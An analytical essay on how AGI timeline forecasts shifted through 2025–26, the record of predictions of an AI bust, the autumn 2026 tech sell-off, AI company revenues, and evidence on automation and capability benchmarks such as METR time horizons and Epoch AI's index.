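On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed median dates of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI. The test for general AI includes a robotics task, which probably explains some of the gap, as robots have been late on most physical milestones. The earlier date may also partly reflect whether forecasters expect anyone to run the tests, since companies have little financial incentive to teach their best chatbots a 1984 Atari game.

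In 2020, the median forecast was that general AI would arrive in roughly fifty years. Most of the drop in that estimate came before 2025, and the median date has since moved both earlier and later.

| Forecast made | Median date for general AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| Late July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |

The first two dates come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Over the whole period, the median forecast moved 15 months later while about 19 months passed, so forecasters in July 2026 thought general AI was almost as far away as they had at the start of 2025.

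### Why the dates moved out and back

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first. Developers improved them by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens whatever led to the right one. In early 2025, enthusiasts had high hopes that skill in mathematics and code would carry over to messier work. Wiblin reports that it mostly didn't, and that the models became much better at logic but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event.

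He gives two technical reasons why forecasters also came to expect slower gains. First, more than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer. The world had enough chips to let them think for a minute about ordinary questions, but not for ten minutes or a hundred. Second, reinforcement learning was extremely inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, not which step went wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word.

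Some older worries also became more prominent. AI programs impressed people in demonstrations more than they changed workplaces, and unlike new employees, they didn't improve during their first months in a job. Even *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year, moved its dates back by one to two years. Its first model had not accounted for the tendency of improvements to become harder to find.

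Wiblin said in the same episode that he wasn't confident in this explanation, because companies had always found something new to scale up when the last method stopped producing gains. Opinion had turned again by the time he published the episode. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) calls the earlier episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, as "slop" and said they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

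People changed their minds mainly because of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found they could trust with sizeable projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved the problems that were supposed to stand in the way, such as learning on the job. Larger and better-trained models made fewer mistakes at each step. Unexpectedly fast revenue growth also changed minds, as did a Redwood Research study which found that the cost of AI's successful work on software tasks had stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge. Models were thinking for longer largely because people gave them bigger tasks. Wiblin withdrew much of his argument about thinking time and brought his own predicted date forward by about a year.

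One remaining worry is that models still do badly at open-ended work with slow feedback, such as running a business. An AI that manages a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin points out that no existing test shows whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, so people can look at the same results and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

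The swing of 2025–26 gives some support to the suspicion that forecasts follow the mood. Wiblin's preferred measure of machine ability, an Epoch AI index that combines some 40 benchmarks, rose at a steady pace from September 2024 until mid-2026. During that time, the forecast date moved more than two years later and then halfway back. Forecasters had reasons for each move, but one of the main reasons for the first lasted only about six months. Still, two years is a small error for a question this uncertain, and a swing of that size can't explain why the date fell from fifty years away to fewer than ten.

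### The tournament of 2022

In tournaments, experts and people with a proven record of forecasting answer the same questions. From June to October 2022, before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments on world affairs. Some of the questions were about AI and could be checked within three years. The institute later compared the forecasts with the results, and this table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

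| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Progress on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Progress on MMLU (exam questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Progress on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The median expert had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster had expected it in 2035. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced systems that had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's graders confirmed DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had hired former medallists to mark its system's answers.

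Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more each time. The experts gave the Olympiad result an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the outcome favours the experts' forecast by nearly four to one. Superforecasters typically start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust, which is roughly what Hanson and Caplan recommend. This method worked well in politics, where most years resemble the one before, but it made them slower than the specialists to accept that AI might reach a benchmark.

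Four questions are too few to rank the groups in general, especially since better language models drove all four results. Across the whole tournament, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

By early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known figures in AI safety, had recorded different forecasts of whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. The Olympiad has official marks, but people still argued over the terms of the bet, which required the AI to be built before the Olympiad. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the same event,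 traders disputed whether a strict reading of that requirement should delay the payout. One feared that a bettor would admit to losing under the exact terms but still claim to be right in spirit. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, reports that traders now have a rude word for people who predict an event correctly but lose money because of the exact wording of the terms.

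## Predictions of a bust, and what the economy and the machines did next

People who predict the end of an AI boom seldom bet on it, and without a bet they seldom give a date, so most of the warnings since 2016 are hard to score. They did give reasons, though, and some have held up better than others.

### Hanson's pipes

Hanson's 2016 essay *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* compares deep learning to an invention in plumbing. An invention that made every kind of pipe cheaper could bring gains as large as everything we now spend on pipes. One that improved only the very largest pipes would make for vivid demonstrations but a modest total gain, because most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. As an invented example, suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on pipes, $10 billion of it on the largest. Halving the cost of the largest pipes would save $5 billion, while cutting the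 cost of all pipes by a tenth would save $10 billion.

Hanson thought that deep learning was suited to large prediction problems, because it needed plenty of data and expensive specialists, while most business predictions use small data sets and simple methods. He had passed on an expert's remark that most firms asking for advanced AI really needed linear regression (fitting a straight line) on cleaned-up data, and almost everyone who did such work agreed. He also heard that firms were using the new methods because they were fashionable, even where older ones would have worked better, so the net effect might even be a loss.

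As a test, he added that if these methods were going to automate half of all jobs within two decades, the business of making predictions from data would soon have to become vastly larger, with an "awe-inspiring rate of success". Even if self-driving cars displaced most drivers within a few decades, job automation would stay within its historical range. To leave that range, automation would have to displace workers in about ten more occupations of that size. Hanson wrote that to the extent the boom rested on grander hopes than this, it "must soon bust".

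The prediction of a bust "soon" gave no date, but investment in AI companies did not peak until 2021, and private investment passed that peak in 2024. Hanson's description of 2016 was probably fair. At that time, a firm that wanted deep learning had to collect its own examples and hire people to train a network on them. A firm that uses a language model now types a request, because the developer has already paid for the data and the training. Only building such a model requires a very large operation. One reader of *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* asked whether the boom would bust or be superseded by more general systems that needed less supervision and less data. The second possibility was closer to what happened, although the new systems need far more data to train.

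The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece from Oxford, makes the same kind of argument. It argues that AI will do little for productivity in care, construction or hospitality, and that because manufacturing and professions such as law and banking make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20%. The arithmetic is right, but 20% is a large gain if it comes quickly. An economy growing at 2% a year needs more than nine years to grow by that much.

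### Warnings from 2018 to 2026

Filip Piekniewski, a machine vision researcher, published the blog post *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way* in May 2018. He argued that laboratories were using vastly more computing power for modest gains, and that a fatal accident involving an Uber test car had shown that self-driving technology was still far from ready. He thought a winter was almost certain, but that its timing, like that of a stock market crash, was impossible to predict. Popular Science also raised the possibility of another winter that year, and in January 2020 the BBC asked researchers whether one was about to begin.

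These writers were right that self-driving cars were late. But Piekniewski was wrong about computing power, at least for language. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger version of an existing design, five months after the BBC asked its question.

In a Future of Life Institute podcast dated six days before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Hanson said that the AI boom was past its peak. His interviewer understood the cyclical view to predict a period with little interest, little funding and few papers. In January 2024, Brooks warned his readers that another AI winter might be imminent, but private investment in AI rose by 45% that year.

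From 2025, most of the warnings were about money. The blog Noahpinion said the AI sector "could very well crash in the next year or two" and warned that AI might be all that protected the American economy from the effects of tariffs. In *Digital Gods, Cardboard Brains, & the Coming AI Bust*, DeLong (2026) predicted in May a "spectacular" financial correction and described the AI companies as financed by a circular flow of chip money and belief. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a debate with the investor Michael Burry, one participant is surprised that a chatbot set off trillions of dollars of spending and points out that the big software companies have become capital-intensive hardware companies.

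The National Memo's *Expert Warns That AI Bust Is Now Inevitable* reports the simplest version of the case for a bust. Asad Ramzanali, a policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, compared about $700 billion of investment in 2026 with the $2 trillion in yearly AI revenue he said was needed to recoup the spending.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2016 | The boom "must soon bust" | None | Investment rose to a peak in 2021 |
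| Piekniewski, May 2018 | An AI winter | None | Much larger language models, from 2020 |
| BBC, January 2020 | Asked whether a winter was near | None | GPT-3 on sale in June 2020 |
| Hanson, November 2022 | The boom is past its peak | None | Deals fell until 2023, then reached new highs |
| Brooks, January 2024 | A winter may be just around the corner | None | Private investment up 45% in 2024 |
| DeLong, May 2026 | A "spectacular" financial correction | None | Chip shares down over 43% from their June peak by late November |
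| The Korea Times, October 2026 | The bubble will burst, "when, not if" | None | The same fall in share prices |

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq composite, an index dominated by technology shares, set a record on 6 October 2026 and soon began to fall. The first very bad day was 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 15%, as investors worried that the result would slow data-centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, a much broader index, fell 4.4%.

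By 25 November the Nasdaq-100 index had briefly fallen 20% below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) adds that an index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June peak. Anthropic's shares, sold to the public at $83 the week before, were trading 11% lower. Investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Nvidia fell by another 7.36% on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

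People who warned about share prices can therefore claim some success. The latest fall is still much smaller than the dot-com crash, but the Nasdaq composite took two and a half years, between 2000 and 2002, to lose more than three-quarters of its value. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, did not claim to know whether the latest fall was a real turning point.

Few of the reasons investors gave for selling were about what AI can do. One analyst, quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), blamed higher interest rates, which threaten an expansion that relies on debt. Others mentioned new tariffs and the election. Orders for AI equipment seem to have held up at first. The server maker Dell raised its yearly forecasts for the third time in 2026, but its shares still fell 5.7%. Its rival HPE raised its revenue forecast, and its shares fell 16.3% in a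 day. But Ambarella, a smaller chip designer, forecast less revenue than analysts had expected.

### Paying customers

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson listed signs that would distinguish a real break in the trend from another burst of excitement. Customers would pay for the new products. Specialists' wages would rise, as would the prices of computers suited to the technology and of shares in the companies likely to own the software. Automation would speed up or spread to different kinds of jobs. Hanson doubted that any such break was under way, so he had little reason to choose signs that were bound to appear.

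He called customers the most straightforward sign, and they have appeared. OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to more than $20 billion a year later. The latest figure, nearly $70 billion, comes from unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). It is hard to reconcile with an August report of a little over $40 billion, so it may be too high. Anthropic's run rate was more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to the single source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

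A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the past year. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13.1 billion, well below its run rate at the end of the year. Run rates also don't measure profit, and Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts* (2026) reports the analyst Benedict Evans's warning that competition between similar models could leave little of it. Still, people are paying for AI, and Hanson's question was whether they would.

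### A tenth of one percent

Hanson also said that $1 billion of revenue would be tiny in the world economy. We can repeat his comparison with the latest figures. Taking world output as roughly $120 trillion a year, the two laboratories' combined run rate is

($70 billion + $65 billion) / $120,000 billion = 0.11%.

With the August figure for OpenAI, the combined revenue of the two leading AI companies is 0.09% of world output.

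A sceptic can fairly call this almost nothing. Hanson pictures the economy as nested circles, with deep learning inside machine learning, then AI, computers, technology and the whole economy. He argues that anyone expecting an economy-wide change should look for it in the outer circles, and suggests watching for when computers and software earn as much as human workers. If workers receive about half of world output, or $60 trillion, the two companies would have to grow more than 400-fold to match that by themselves. At 30% a year, which is fast for most companies, that would take about 23 years.

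An enthusiast can use the same figure. OpenAI's run rate grew about twelvefold between the end of 2024 and Axios's report 21 months later. If the two companies' combined run rate kept growing at that pace, it would match the world's wages within five years. The share of world output is also about a hundred times the roughly 0.001% that Hanson was discussing in 2022.

Neither calculation is a forecast. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%. At that rate, its revenue would exceed the output of the entire world within 21 months of July 2026, which will not happen. The 0.11% share is also only rough. It overstates the laboratories' own contribution because their revenue includes what they pass on to chipmakers and data centres, whereas output counts only the value each company adds. It also leaves out Google's AI products and whatever customers gain beyond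 what they pay. Correcting for these would not settle the argument about how long the growth will last.

### Prices, spending and pay

In 2022 Hanson doubted that AI was the main reason for the price of Google or Apple shares. That would be much harder to argue now. According to a J.P. Morgan analysis cited by Planet Money, 42 AI-related companies account for around two-thirds of the rise in the S&P 500 since early 2024. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) compares share prices with companies' average earnings and marks the present boom alongside 1929 and the dot-com years. The ratio was about 40 in late 2025, compared with a dot-com peak of about 44.

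Prices are an ambiguous sign, however, as Hanson himself pointed out. Even a 5% chance that Google would become the pivotal company could substantially affect its share price. Suppose that if it did, its shares would be worth 20 times as much as otherwise (an invented figure). They should then sell for 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times the ordinary price, so even investors who thought a revolution very unlikely could nearly double the price. If they lowered the chance from 5% to 2%, the shares would lose 29% of their value without any bad news about the machines.

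Hardware sales are easier to interpret. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres. Hanson's sign was about prices, not revenue, but a company can hardly double sales on this scale without strong demand.

Much of the demand comes from a few large buyers. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the four companies' capital spending at $410 billion in 2025 and their planned spending for 2026 at $725 billion. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, later raised their plans. Not all of this pays for AI, but the planned total is more than five times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramzanali's $2 trillion is about fifteen times that run rate. The two companies are only part of the market, so the true gap between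 spending and revenue is smaller, but AI revenue would still have to grow several-fold before the chips wear out or become obsolete.

Chip sales are therefore a less independent sign than they appear. Cloud companies buy the same chips whether customers are already paying for AI or the companies only expect them to, and Nvidia's accounts look the same in both cases for a year or two.

Specialists' pay has risen too. The interviewer told Hanson in 2022 that machine learning researchers were already very highly paid. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and offers to a few top employees are a poor measure of general pay. Still, no such figures circulated during the expert systems boom.

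### Which jobs machines are taking

Hanson had his own evidence for the last sign. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated particular American jobs were between 1999 and 2019. The reports covered 832 types of job, which Hanson rounded up to 900 in the interview. They came with ratings of many other features of each job, such as how much it involves repeating the same tasks.

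Scholl and Hanson asked which features predicted how automated a job was. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together accounted for about 15% of the variation between reports. The 25 best features accounted for about 55%. The strongest was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which seems to describe factory machinery more than neural networks.

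They then looked for changes over time, and found no shift in which job features predicted automation. If deep learning had brought a new kind of automation, different features should have begun to predict it, perhaps good eyesight or a command of language instead of machine-paced work. The average reported level of automation did not change significantly either, and when a job became more automated, its pay and employment did not change in any consistent direction. The main change was that jobs had become more suitable for automation. *Automation*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, estimates that this was enough to raise automation by about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between jobs.

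The blog also acknowledges a serious limitation, which is that the experts' standards may have changed over time. They might have rated a payroll clerk with a spreadsheet "highly automated" in 1999, and given the same rating in 2019 to a clerk whose software did most of the work, because everyone's software had improved. In that case, automation could have increased greatly without changing the average rating. The finding about which features predict automation is less affected, since a change in standards that applied equally to all jobs would leave their order the same.

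The data also contain fewer than two reports per job over the whole twenty years, which is little evidence of how any one job changed. An average over all jobs can also hide a revolution that begins in a few, such as programming and call-centre work. If 20 of the 832 jobs became more automated by a full standard deviation and the rest stayed the same, the unweighted average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations.

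Scholl and Hanson went further in their summary, suggesting that workers have "little to fear" even if a revolution does come. This does not follow. Small increases in automation may have no measurable effect on pay because workers move to the tasks that remain, but they can't if machines take those tasks too.

A 2022 study by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics supported the narrower conclusion. It examined employment since 1999, and projections to 2029, in occupations often cited as losing jobs to automation, and found little support for a general acceleration of job losses. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to his Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, relaying his co-author's message that five more years of data didn't change the results much. But useful AI agents had barely arrived by then, and ratings take time to reflect changes in workplaces.

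The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census question. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. This might be the fashionable overuse that Hanson described in 2016.

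Software shows a similar gap. According to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code was evidently not the only thing limiting how much software programmers released.

Employment among young workers comes closest to the pattern that Scholl and Hanson looked for. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, it is affecting a new kind of job, since office work for recent graduates has little to do with the speed of equipment. Employers may also have cut junior hiring because interest rates were high or because they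 hired too many people in 2021, but neither explains very well why the gap should follow exposure to AI. The paper found no widespread displacement, so Hanson's last sign has appeared at most among young workers in the most exposed jobs.

### Testing the machines separately

All of these signs concern money or work, so they can't show directly whether technical progress has stalled. Two measures of machine ability are more direct.

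METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done against the clock. For each model it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes a person:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and β is 1 (an invented value), the model succeeds at one-hour tasks 80% of the time and at sixteen-hour tasks 20% of the time. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that people can safely give the model four-hour tasks, because it fails at half of them.

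Few AI models have been tested on all of the roughly 40 benchmarks in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch AI therefore uses a statistical model to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, which lets it compare AI models that were tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon (METR) | Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
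| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

Neither measure shows a stall. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. The index rose by 24.7 points between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, about 14 a year, compared with about 9 a year between GPT-4 and o1. Private investment fell in 2022 and 2023, then more than tripled in two years, but the index had no comparable dip or jump.

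Both measures have known faults. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. More importantly, it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable, because its set contains too few tasks that long. The measure can therefore no longer be used to tell whether progress among the best models is slowing or accelerating. Its tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions, fixed requirements and a score at the end.

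The index has no natural unit. A rise from 150 to 167 means that a model does better on harder benchmarks, but nobody can say how many jobs those 17 points correspond to, or whether the improvement is bigger than one from 125 to 142. The score could rise steadily while growth in usefulness slows or accelerates. The benchmarks also contain mistakes. When Epoch AI revised its FrontierMath collection in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

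These faults make it hard to tell how close the machines are to replacing workers, but they are much weaker grounds for claiming that progress had stopped by September 2026. The Institute for New Economic Thinking makes nearly that claim, writing that the attempt to reach "superintelligent" language models by scaling them up "has reached a dead end", alongside its argument that AI is a financial bubble. The attempt may well fail, since a rising index doesn't show that scaling leads to superintelligence. But either claim could be true without the other, and the sell-off supports only the claim about a bubble.

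### Why a crash would not confirm the cycle

The dot-com boom ended in the kind of crash people now predict for AI. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001, yet its yearly sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. Many other internet companies disappeared. Investors had been badly wrong about what the companies were worth and when they would make money, but a growing number of people bought things online.

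Hanson counts the dot-com boom, which partly involved AI, among his earlier bursts. By his standard it was a disappointment, because machines did not displace workers any faster afterwards. That judgment is consistent, but it relies on the employment record rather than the crash, so his evidence would be just as good if share prices had fallen gradually in 2000.

Planet Money describes how bubbles form and burst, a pattern the economist Charles Kindleberger set out in 1978. A bubble often starts with a good reason for excitement, such as a revolutionary technology. Investors then borrow to buy at inflated prices, and the debts remain when prices fall. According to a summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval Politika's *Глобальный крах бума искусственного интеллекта*, a 2018 study found that a major market bubble had accompanied each of the most revolutionary innovations of the past two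 centuries.

If that is even roughly true, a crash can hardly help us to tell a revolution from a false alarm. Suppose that 90% of truly transformative technologies go through a crash on the way, and 95% of overhyped ones do (both figures are invented). Someone who gave AI a 25% chance of being transformative before the crash should afterwards give it

(0.25 × 0.90) / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 24%.

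A crash could still cause a slowdown, because the laboratories need investors' money to train larger models. A political decision to block data centres could have the same effect. Either slowdown would look much like the start of an AI winter, and a flat index in 2028 would not be enough to tell whether progress had stopped for lack of ideas or lack of money. The dot-com comparison is a little too comforting, because fibre-optic cable from the 1990s stayed useful for decades, whereas an AI chip may be outdated in a few years. Debt also played a smaller part in the dot-com boom than in the AI boom, and Krugman expects an AI bust to cause a worse recession than the dot-com bust did.

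The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) quotes the investor Ruchir Sharma, who thinks the damage from a bust would be "severe but not permanent" and that AI would keep advancing as the speculation faded.

A bust might speed up automation. Planet Money points to research suggesting that businesses often replace workers with technology during recessions, when they are looking for savings. But a downturn could also leave them with less money to spend on AI, which would slow automation. If the first effect were stronger, employers would be replacing more of their staff with AI while investors were abandoning AI companies.
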